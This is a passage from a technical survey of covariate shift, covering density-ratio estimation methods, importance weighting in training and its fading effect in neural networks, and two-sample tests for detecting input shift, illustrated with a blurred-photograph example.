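In the photograph example, suppose one feature marks blurred images and another marks clear ones. Then H has 0.2 and 0.8 on its diagonal, h is (0.7, 0.3), and with λ = 0 the weights are 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks the weights to 2.33 and 0.33, and the self-normalised accuracy becomes 79.1%, which only partly corrects for the shift. The evaluator chooses λ and σ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which can also be computed with a formula and takes about as much computation as fitting the model once.

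All these methods give 3.5 and 0.375 when there are only two kinds of image. They differ in how they smooth over inputs too varied to count. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, showed that they belong to one family. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function f and measures how far the true ratio w is from a model r by the gap between f(w) and the tangent to f at r:

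f(w) − f(r) − f′(r)(w − r).

Averaged over the source, the only term that contains both w and r is E_P[w f′(r)], which equals E_Q[f′(r)]. The evaluator can therefore minimise the divergence without knowing w, for any choice of f:

| Method | f(t) | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fitting | (t − 1)²/2 | ½E_P[r²] − E_Q[r] |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_P[r] − E_Q[log r] |
| Domain classifier with logistic loss | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_P[log(1 + r)] + E_Q[log(1 + 1/r)] |

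Kernel mean matching is closely related to the first row. Without a penalty, the least-squares solution satisfies Hα = h, so the weighted source average of every feature in φ equals its target average.

Tuning has mattered at least as much as the choice of f. On the normally distributed data described above, Sugiyama and colleagues found KLIEP clearly more accurate than a domain classifier. Kanamori and colleagues repeated the test and found the domain classifier as accurate as uLSIF, although uLSIF was 5 to 10 times faster. They had tuned the classifier's penalty as well as its kernel width, which probably explains the different result. Kernel mean matching with the median distance did poorly. The test was also easy, with a mean squared weight of only about 2.7 regardless of the number of features.

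With a neural network, the least-squares loss can also fall without limit during training. The loss decreases as r grows at the target inputs, and a flexible network can make r enormous at exactly those points while keeping it small at the source inputs. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this "train-loss hacking". In its image experiments, the training loss of the uncorrected networks fell quickly while their performance on test data dropped or failed to improve. The paper corrects the loss so that it cannot fall below a floor. The logistic version seemed less prone to the problem.

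### When source and target are easy to tell apart

A domain classifier that is almost always right produces poor weights. It gives nearly every source input a probability c close to zero of being a target input, so nearly all the weight goes to the few source inputs that it misclassifies as target inputs. It also estimates those large weights inaccurately. Changing c from 0.999 to 0.999999 hardly affects the classifier's loss but multiplies the weight by about a thousand, so the training data barely constrain the weight. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows in a plot that the loss becomes flatter around its minimum as the two distributions move apart.

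Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the *density-chasm problem*. It appeared in their experiments when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Two bell curves of equal width reach 20 nats when their means are 6.3 standard deviations apart, and the best possible classifier can then tell which curve a sample came from 99.9% of the time. In a one-dimensional example with a single unknown parameter, 10,000 samples from each distribution still gave an estimate far from the true value. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

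Source and target can be this easy to separate because of features that don't affect the model's accuracy. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, give an example with two independent features. The first, x₁, is normally distributed, with a different mean and spread in source and target. The second, x₂, is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. No source input could have come from the target, so every weight is zero and the estimated accuracy is zero, however good the model is. Weighting on x₁ alone gives the right answer, because the model's loss doesn't depend on x₂.

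The same thing could happen with the photographs if the test images were PNG files and the users' photos were JPEGs. A domain classifier with access to the file format would separate them perfectly. It would give the test images tiny weights whose relative sizes meant very little, and self-normalisation would scale these up until they looked normal. If five of the 1,000 test images were JPEGs, those five would receive all the weight.

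### Relative ratios, telescoping and fewer dimensions

A *relative density ratio* compares the target with a mixture of source and target instead of with the source alone:

w_α(x) = Q(x) / (αQ(x) + (1 − α)P(x)).

The relative ratio can never exceed 1/α, even where the ordinary ratio is infinite. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, estimate it with the uLSIF formula, except that H becomes an average over the mixture. In their examples with 300 points from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as α grew, because the function being learned was smoother. But they wanted to compare distributions, and the relative ratio has the wrong value for correcting a score. With α = 0.5, the weights for blurred and clear images are 1.56 and 0.55, and the self-normalised accuracy is 84.6%, only a little more than two-fifths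 of the way from 90% to the true 77.5%.

Telescoping leaves the ratio itself unchanged and breaks its estimation into easier steps. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate data sets between the two samples, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_{m−1}/p_m).

Telescoping creates the intermediate data by randomly pairing inputs from the two ends and either averaging them in gradually changing proportions or swapping their features a few at a time. If ten equal steps covered the 6.3 standard deviations between the bell curves, the best classifier for each step would be right only about 62% of the time, so its loss would depend strongly on the probabilities it assigns. In the one-dimensional example, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On correlated normal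 data with up to 320 dimensions, it stayed accurate up to about 80 nats, while single classifiers failed beyond about 20. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) extends the idea by using one classifier to distinguish several distributions at once.

Telescoping makes the weights easier to estimate, but evaluation also needs weights that don't vary too much. The bell curves 6.3 standard deviations apart have a mean squared weight of e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷, so a weighted score would have almost no effective sample even with exact weights. Rhodes and colleagues tested their method on other tasks, such as learning representations and modelling images, which don't require averaging a loss over the source with these weights.

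Another proposal is to transform the inputs before estimating the ratio. Kimura and Hino describe a method that uses an invertible neural network to map both distributions into a shared space where they are closer together. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* argues that this can't work because an invertible map preserves the ratio, and so can't bring the distributions closer. This is true of KL divergence, which no invertible map can change, but a transformation may still make the ratio easier for a particular model to fit. To reduce the divergence, the map has to discard information, as dropping the file format does.

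### Mandoline: weighting on slices chosen by the user

In Mandoline, a method by Chen and colleagues, the user chooses which information to keep by writing *slicing functions*, which are simple yes-or-no rules such as "the image is blurred" or "the text contains the word *not*". The method then estimates the density ratio from the outputs of these rules, not from the raw inputs.

The justification divides the properties of an input into four groups:

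- g: properties that shift, affect the model's performance, and are known to the user
- h: properties that shift and affect performance, but that the user has missed
- a: properties that shift but have no bearing on the labels or the loss
- b: properties whose distribution, given the others, stays the same.

If P(y | x) stays the same, weights based on g and h give the correct target score, and the user can ignore a and b. The source must contain every combination of g values that occurs in the target, but the values of a need not overlap at all. In the two-feature example, x₁ belongs to g and x₂ to a. Nobody can verify this division from the data alone, because no source example has a target value of x₂. The user has to judge from knowledge of the problem whether x₂ can be ignored.

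Mandoline fits the weights with a version of KLIEP in which log ŵ is the sum of one term for each slice and one for each pair of slices that the user marks as dependent. This keeps the number of parameters small, whereas a separate weight for each combination of 20 slices would require about a million. A keyword rule can misjudge whether an example belongs to its slice, so the user can supply estimates of how often each rule is right, and the method then averages over the possible true slice memberships. Mandoline uses half of the source sample to fit the weights and the other half to compute the score.

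Chen and colleagues prove a three-part bound on the error. The first part measures how much the missed properties h differ between source and target among inputs with the same g. The second comes from wrong estimates of the rules' reliability. The third is sampling error, which grows with the largest weight and shrinks as 1/√n. More data reduces only the third part. Weighting on slices therefore keeps the weights smaller but may introduce bias.

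In the first experiment, which resembles the photograph example, models classified faces from CelebA as male or female, and Chen and colleagues raised the share of blurred images from 1% in the source to 30% in the target. One of the models was right on 97.5% of clear images and 91% of blurred ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With the data set's own "blurry" label as the only slice, Mandoline's estimates were off by 0.16 percentage points on average. Estimates from a domain classifier were off by about 0.5 points, while kernel mean matching and uLSIF did no better than the uncorrected score, which was off by about 1.8. The slice was certain to match the shift in this experiment, because blur was the property the researchers had changed.

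The researchers compared the methods on two further tasks. In the first, a model labels online comments from the CivilComments data set as toxic or not. The researchers changed how often the comments mentioned eight identity groups. The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The source was SNLI, a standard data set, and the target was MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text. The slices for this task recorded which class the model predicted and how uncertain it was. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

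| Method | CivilComments | SNLI to MNLI, three classes | SNLI to MNLI, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.62 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Domain classifier | 0.03 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.25 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| uLSIF | 0.39 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Mandoline | 0.12 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The domain classifier was the most accurate method on CivilComments, and Mandoline was almost as accurate. Replacing the data set's identity labels with keyword rules, such as searching for "man" or "male", didn't make Mandoline less accurate. On the inference task, Mandoline's advantage was clearest in the worst case. Its largest error in estimating three-class accuracy across eight models was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for the other methods. With only eight models, the uncertainty ranges of the average three-class errors overlap. For two classes, every standard weighting method was worse on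 average than no correction.

Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on HANS, a set of inference examples designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. In every HANS example, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and in half of the examples it doesn't follow from the first. Among SNLI examples with the same overlap, the second sentence doesn't follow in only 1.7%. They added 1% of HANS to the SNLI source and used the rest of HANS as the target. With a single slice for word overlap, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points, because examples in this slice were much harder in the target than in the source. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points.

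A domain classifier built on a large language model was off by 1.2 points, and adding its predictions as one more slice reduced Mandoline's error to 0.6 points. The classifier had learned to identify the few HANS examples in the source, which were the ones that needed more weight. Perfect recognition of target-like inputs is useful when the source contains some of them. The experiment also shows a drawback of coarse slices. The relation between input and label must hold within each slice, which is a stronger requirement than covariate shift on the full inputs. An evaluator without target labels would have had no direct way to tell that the first estimate was off by 16.9 points.

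Later work has mostly confirmed this dependence on assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists slice-based weighting as a current way to estimate performance without labels. It notes that researchers have studied such methods mainly under strong assumptions about the source of the change, whereas in practice a population change can coincide with data faults. A hospital might receive older patients and start recording body weight in pounds in the same month. Enabe and Provasi trained a neural network to estimate the ratio, constraining the estimated weights to match chosen target averages. On real tabular data, models trained with these weights made fewer target errors than models trained with older direct methods. The method's guarantee on the target risk failed in one case, and how often it held across data splits varied with the size of the label shift.

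### Theory for ratios without an upper limit

Most theory about estimated weights assumes that the density ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly. An evaluator can rarely count on either. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes neither. In one example, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target density is −log x, so the ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0.

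Their method first estimates the relative ratio w_α, which is bounded and therefore easier to learn. It then cuts off values too close to the limit of 1/α, and finally converts the result back to the ordinary ratio:

w = (1 − α)w_α / (1 − αw_α).

The last step removes the bias that relative weights would otherwise cause. The cut-off rises as the sample grows, so its effect eventually disappears.

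Instead of an upper limit, Liu and colleagues assume that E_P[wᵐ] is finite for some m greater than 2 and that the relative ratio is smooth. The error of the estimated weights then shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −(ι/(2ι + 1))(1 − 4/m), where n is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and ι ≥ ½ measures the smoothness. This bound shrinks only if m is greater than 4, which is a stronger condition than the theorem states. Even when every moment is finite, the rate at the lowest smoothness is close to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

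Estimating the weights can thus require far more data than using them. For regression, Liu and colleagues get nearly the best possible rate at every level of smoothness they consider if the number of unlabelled inputs grows like the number of labelled ones to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). At the lowest smoothness the power is 2, which means, ignoring constants, a million unlabelled inputs for 1,000 labelled ones. Other recent analyses also allow unlimited ratios, under different smoothness conditions, but they bound the average error, whereas Liu and colleagues' bound holds with high probability for a given sample.

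### Checking the weights

An evaluator can check estimated weights without target labels by computing their mean before self-normalising, since true weights average 1 over the source. The overconfident domain classifier described earlier, whose log-odds are twice as large as they should be, would give blurred images a weight of 49 and clear ones 0.56, for a mean of about 10.

The next check is balance, meaning that the weighted source average of each feature should be close to its plain average in the target. With the overconfident classifier's weights, 96% of the weighted test set would be blurred, compared with 70% of users' photos. Least-squares fitting and kernel mean matching balance the features they use almost by design, so the check is more informative on features they did not use, such as squares and products of the original ones, and on inputs held out from the fitting. Balance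 matters most for features that affect the model's errors. An imbalance in file format may be harmless, and removing it could ruin the weights.

Balance should be read together with the effective sample size, because equal weights have the largest possible effective sample size but correct nothing, and weights that balance every feature may rest on a handful of examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports the effective sample size alongside the domain classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random target input above a random source input. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two apart. In the photograph example, the AUROC would be 0.75 if blur were the only difference. A value near 1 suggests poor overlap, or an irrelevant feature that reveals which dataset an input came from.

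The largest weights are worth checking. The evaluator can compute what share of the total weight belongs to the top 1% of examples, and how much the score changes when their weights are capped or the examples are left out. Looking at the examples themselves is often quicker. If the five test images with the largest weights are all JPEGs, the domain classifier has probably learned the file format.

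## Does reweighting the training data produce a better model?

In the photograph example, the weights corrected the classifier's score from 90% to 77.5% but left the classifier unchanged. Its developers might now want to use the same weights to retrain it, counting each blurred training image 3.5 times and each clear one 0.375 times. A score computed with the true weights is right on average for any fixed model. In training, however, the weights matter only if they change the resulting model, and that depends on what the model can express.

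### When the model cannot express the truth

Shimodaira (2000) showed that weighting helps when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. The standard example is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose that y = x² plus some noise, and that the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 in the source and on 2 in the target. With unlimited source data, ordinary least squares gives the line y = 2x, but the best line for the target is y = 4x − 3. Covariate shift holds exactly, since the curve is the same in both. The best lines differ because no line fits the whole curve, and least squares tolerates larger errors where inputs are rare.

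Excluding the noise, the line y = 2x has a mean squared error of 2 on the source and 7 on the target. If the developers multiply each training example's squared error by w(x), least squares gives y = 4x − 3 instead, which lowers the error on the target to 2 but raises the error on the source to 7.

### When the model can express the truth

A model is *well-specified* if some choice of its parameters gives the true relation. If the true relation in the example were y = 3x − 1, least squares would converge to it with or without weights, because the same line is correct for all inputs. Weighting would only add variance. In large samples, the weighted line's error on the target, beyond the noise, would be e (about 2.7) times that of the unweighted line. This factor is the mean squared weight, which is also the factor by which the weights reduce the effective sample size of a test set.

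Least squares is a case of *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Shimodaira had shown that for a well-specified model, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted versions in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, compared it with every possible method, including those that use unlabelled target inputs. They proved that with n labelled source examples and d parameters, its excess risk on the target (its risk minus that of the true model) is, with high probability, at most a constant times

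Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) log(d) / n.

Here I_P and I_Q are the *Fisher information* matrices of the source and target, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. I_P measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and I_Q measures how much an error in each parameter raises the risk on the target. They also proved that no method can guarantee an average excess risk below Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / (50n) for all true parameters in a neighbourhood. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

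This result does not require the density ratio to have an upper limit, which makes a large difference when there are many features. A shift that makes a weighted test score unreliable may have little effect on a model trained without weights. In the earlier example with 100 independent features, each with a mean 0.3 higher on the target, the mean squared weight was about 8,100. For a well-specified linear regression, this shift raises Ge and colleagues' trace from 100 to 109, so the unweighted fit is only 9% less accurate. The corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is more than 7,000 times as large.

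Ge and colleagues proved that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires an upper limit on the weights, and they proved its optimality only for specially constructed cases.

They argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because modern models are large enough to express almost any relation. This is reasonable with respect to expressiveness, but their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the data determine every parameter. A neural network with more parameters than training examples usually meets neither condition.

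### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression is a more flexible method than fitting a line. It chooses a function f to minimise

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The kernel determines which functions are available.

Weighting is unnecessary if the model can represent the true function and the density ratio has an upper limit. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, proved that when no weight exceeds B, the unweighted method attains the best possible worst-case error, up to a logarithmic factor. That error is about what n/B examples would give without a shift. The user needs to know only B about the shift to choose the penalty strength, λ. A larger B calls for a weaker penalty, because the error that smoothing adds can be up to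 B times as large on the target as on the source. For one common type of kernel, λ should halve when B rises eightfold.

The penalty matters when there is a covariate shift. Without one, minimising the squared error over all functions whose norm does not exceed that of the true function works just as well. Ma and colleagues constructed shifts for which this constrained method does worse. If B grows like n^(2/3), its worst-case error does not approach zero as n grows, while that of the penalised method shrinks like n^(−2/9).

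The density ratio may also have no upper limit but a finite mean square V². This happens, for example, when the target and source are normal distributions centred on zero, with variances 1 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues' argument for leaving out the weights then no longer holds. They proved that a weighted version is nearly optimal if the user caps the weights at √(nV²) and the kernel meets an extra condition. Its error is roughly what n/V² examples would give without a shift.

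These results assume that the method can represent the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied the case where it can't, and found the same pattern as with the line and the curve. Unweighted kernel regression converges to the best available approximation on the source, and the weighted version converges to the best one on the target. These two limits can differ for linear and polynomial kernels, and for methods that approximate a kernel with a fixed number of random features. They are the same for a Gaussian kernel, because it can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired.

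Gogolashvili and colleagues also find clipping more useful in training than it was in scoring. They raise the cap on the weights as the sample size n grows, so the bias from clipping disappears. With a fixed number of features and the least smooth functions they consider, their error bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the weights have an upper limit, but only like n^(−1/4) if they don't. Clipping with a suitably rising cap brings the slower rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2).

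All of this theory takes the weights as known. Liu and colleagues estimate weights that have no upper limit, but they assume that the model can represent the true function. They list the misspecified case, where weighting is most useful, as an open problem.

### Weighting part of the way

Full weighting removes the bias of a misspecified model but can make the fit unstable. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends a slightly more stable version, such as Shimodaira's, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1.

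Raising the weights to a power below 1 only partly corrects a score, but it can be a good compromise in training. For the curve y = x², a power of one half gives the line y = 3x − 1.25. This line's error on the target is 1.06 above the minimum of 2, compared with 5 above it for the unweighted line, so a power of one half removes nearly four-fifths of the avoidable error. It also adds much less variance than full weighting. If the true relationship were a straight line, a power of one half would raise the estimation error by about 31% in large samples, compared with 172% for full weighting.

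The best power for the importance weights depends on how wrong the model is, how noisy the labels are and how many there are, so developers can't know it exactly. Shimodaira chose it with an information criterion, and the other usual method is importance-weighted cross-validation. Both methods choose a single power. Zhang, Xie and Zhang instead proposed fitting a linear model for each of several powers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averaging the results (*Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, August 2026).

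Each model's share in the average is chosen to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the mean squared difference, over the unlabelled target inputs, between the average's predictions and those of the fully weighted model. The fully weighted model stands in for the best target model because it is nearly unbiased, but it is also noisy, and an average could match it closely just by reproducing its noise. The second term penalises this. It is the product of the estimated noise variance, a measure of how much noise the average shares with the fully weighted model, and a factor φ. Setting φ = 2 makes the criterion an approximately unbiased guide to the target error, while φ = log n favours the unweighted model more strongly as the sample grows.

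For misspecified models, Zhang and colleagues proved that the average does as well in large samples as the best mix of the same candidates. They also proved that for well-specified models, a φ that grows fast enough moves nearly all the share to powers near zero. Both proofs assume that the density ratio has an upper limit and is estimated accurately enough.

In simulations with 50 to 200 labelled examples and a linear model that left out some curved terms, training without weights did well when labels were few and noisy. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell, because the model's bias then made up more of the error. The average with φ = log n stayed competitive throughout.

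For real data, they used United States birth records, with births in 2016 as the source and births in 2024 as the target. The models predicted birth weight from characteristics of the mother, the pregnancy and the infant. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew a small labelled sample from 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled records from 2024, and estimated the importance weights with KLIEP. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over the repetitions, in units of 0.01 kg².

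| Labelled births | Averaging (φ = log n) | One power, chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weighting | Full weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At every sample size, averaging did best and full weighting did worse than no weighting. But the differences are tiny. With 200 births, averaging beat no weighting by about 0.0004 squared kilograms, while a prediction that is off by 450 grams has a squared error of 0.2. The relation between these characteristics and birth weight may also have changed in eight years, which no power of w can correct for.

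### Why the weights fade in neural networks

Fitting a line means trading errors in one place against errors in another, but a large neural network can often fit every training example. Its loss on each example is then close to zero, so the weighted total is also close to zero for any positive weights. Many different networks fit the training data this well, so the weights can affect the result only by changing which of these networks training produces.

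For classifiers, the usual procedure tends to cancel even that influence. Consider a linear classifier, and let mᵢ be the margin of example i, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. The cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is then roughly e^(−c·mᵢ), where c is the overall size of the classifier's parameters. With a weight wᵢ, this becomes

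wᵢ e^(−c·mᵢ) = e^(−c(mᵢ − log(wᵢ)/c)).

In effect, the weight therefore reduces the margin by log(wᵢ)/c. A weight of 256 reduces it by 0.55 when c is 10 and by 0.0055 when c is 1,000. Once the classifier gets every example right, it can always lower the loss further by increasing c, so c keeps growing and the weight's effect shrinks toward zero. Soudry and colleagues had proved that such a classifier approaches the boundary with the largest possible minimum margin, and that boundary depends only on where the examples lie.

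In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same happens in realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the two classes at 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and repeated each run from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that share.

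Networks trained with different weights also largely agreed on individual images. After a majority vote over the nine random starting points for each weighting, an average of 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different starting points, the figure was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because majority voting removes some random variation, but they suggest that a huge change in the weights mattered little more than a change of starting point. The result was similar when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network fitted those labels too.

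The effect of the weights fades as training continues. Under the most extreme weights, the language model BERT needed more than 100 epochs before its predictions settled. Users typically fine-tune it for three or four, so weights can still have a large effect in an ordinary training run. In a ten-class experiment where the weights matched a shift in the test classes, they improved accuracy at first, but the benefit wore off with further training.

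An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect of reweighting. The formula above explains this, since the penalty stops c from growing. Byrd and Lipton found the remedy unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as on the density ratio, and nobody has chosen the penalty for that purpose. Early stopping has the same drawback. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit c, and it did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved some of it in a residual network, for reasons that remained unclear. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, but reducing their weight did not.

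These experiments weighted examples by class, as one would for label shift, rather than by input. The mechanism doesn't depend on where the weights come from, so it should also apply to covariate shift. Fading does no harm if the network has learned the true relation, because the weights then had nothing to correct. But a network can fit every training image, including 200 blurred photographs, and still do badly on new blurred ones.

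### Attempts to restore the effect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally described how the effect of the weights fades as training continues. According to Kimura and Hino's summary, weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margins and the balance between source and target.

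In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed changing the loss. If the loss falls like 1/(c·mᵢ) instead of exponentially, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, however large c becomes. The weights therefore continue to influence the boundary throughout training.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the weights themselves in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*. Estimating a density ratio for images requires good features, which usually come from a trained classifier, but training that classifier well requires the weights. Learning the features from unweighted data first avoids this circularity but biases the features towards the source. Their *dynamic importance weighting* alternates between the two steps throughout training, so that the weights and the features improve together. On three popular datasets, it compared favourably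 with the leading methods of the time. The method is designed for shifts in which the labelling may also change, and Lu and colleagues consider validation data from the target essential for these. Developers who have only unlabelled target inputs can't use it in that form.

The method is also slow, because it solves a kernel mean matching problem to convergence for every small batch of training data. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a substantially faster version and reports the best performance so far among importance-weighting methods.

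## How can one test whether the inputs have changed?

Before estimating any weights, an evaluator can check whether the inputs have changed by running a *two-sample test* on the same two unlabelled samples, one from the source and one from the target. Two samples always differ a little, even when they come from the same distribution, so the test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

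### The logic of the test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The evaluator chooses a significance level α, often 5%, which is the rate of false alarms they will accept. They compute a statistic that tends to be large when the samples come from different distributions. They then find the *p-value*, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the *null hypothesis*, P(x) = Q(x), is true. If the p-value is below α, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the inputs have changed.

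A *permutation test* is a simple way to find the p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which images came from the test set and which from users, so the evaluator can shuffle them. Suppose they draw ten test images, two of them blurred, and ten users' photos, seven of them blurred, a difference of five. They pool the 20 images, split them at random into two groups of ten, and count the blurred images again. Over many shuffles, the two counts differ by five or more about 7% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level. With 20 images from each source and the same proportions, it would be 0.004.

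The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift. When 20% of test images and 70% of users' photos are blurred, this test has a power of about 43% with ten images from each source and more than 99% with 50. A nonsignificant result may therefore mean only that the sample was small. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, so an evaluator who repeats the test every day needs methods for continuous monitoring.

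### The main test statistics

Counting works for blur because an image is either blurred or not. For a continuous feature, such as average brightness, the usual choice is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test*. Let F_P(z) be the share of source inputs with a value of at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share for target inputs. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|, over all values z.

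An input with many features needs one KS test per feature, so false alarms accumulate. Testing each of the 784 pixels of a small image at the 5% level would give about 39 false alarms on average. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing α by the number of tests, K. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. With 100 images from each source, rejection requires a gap of about 0.19 in a single test, but about 0.32 in at least one pixel with 784 corrected tests.

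Testing each feature separately cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between features. If bright images are usually sharp in the source and usually blurred in the target, brightness and sharpness may each still have the same distribution in both. Each KS test then compares two identical distributions, so collecting more images does not help.

The standard test for categories, such as the classes a model predicts, is the *chi-squared test*. For each category in each sample, it compares the number of inputs, O, with the number expected if both samples had the same proportions, E, and adds up (O − E)²/E. Suppose a model labels 500 of 1,000 test images as cats, but 560 of 1,000 users' photos. The expected number of cats is 530 in each sample, the sum over cats and non-cats in both samples is 7.2, and the p-value is about 0.007.

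*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity like the one in kernel mean matching. If X and X′ are independent source inputs and Z and Z′ are independent target inputs, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)].

If the distributions are the same, inputs are as similar across the samples as within them, and MMD² is zero. For the photographs, let k be 1 when two images are both blurred or both clear, and 0 otherwise. Two test images match 68% of the time, two users' photos match 58% of the time, and a test image matches a user's photo 38% of the time, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50. Kernel mean matching chooses its weights to make MMD² as small as possible.

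With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test can in principle detect any difference, including a change in correlation. In practice, the result depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is very narrow, each input is similar only to itself, and if it is very wide, the test detects little except a difference in means. The median distance between inputs is again a common default for the width. Because the test compares every pair of inputs, doubling the sample quadruples the computation.

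The domain classifier, which earlier supplied weights, can also serve as a test. The evaluator pools equal numbers of source and target inputs, trains the classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the inputs have not changed, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power when the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out inputs:

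power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. If blur is the only difference between the photographs, the best classifier is right 75% of the time, and a test on 100 held-out images will almost certainly detect the shift. If a classifier is right only 52% of the time, the test's power is 35% with 1,000 held-out inputs and 99% with 10,000.

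The accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value, and the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target give an idea of what has changed. However, inputs used for training can't also be used for testing. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for the test.

### Learning the kernel

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, combine the two approaches by training a neural network to provide the kernel for an MMD test. They illustrate the need for it with two distributions that each consist of nine clusters in the same nine places. In the source the clusters are round, and in the target each is stretched in its own way. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere, so no single width suits all nine clusters, and the test needs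 many samples. Their kernel is

k(x, z) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(z)) + ε] q(x, z),

where φ is the network, κ is a simple kernel on the network's features, and q is a simple kernel on the raw inputs. The small constant ε, unrelated to the one in the power formula, ensures that the kernel can still register differences that φ ignores.

The network learns to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures the random variation of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ. In large samples, this ratio largely determines the test's power. The evaluator has to learn the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on another, because a kernel fitted to chance differences between the samples would exaggerate those differences if tested on the same data.

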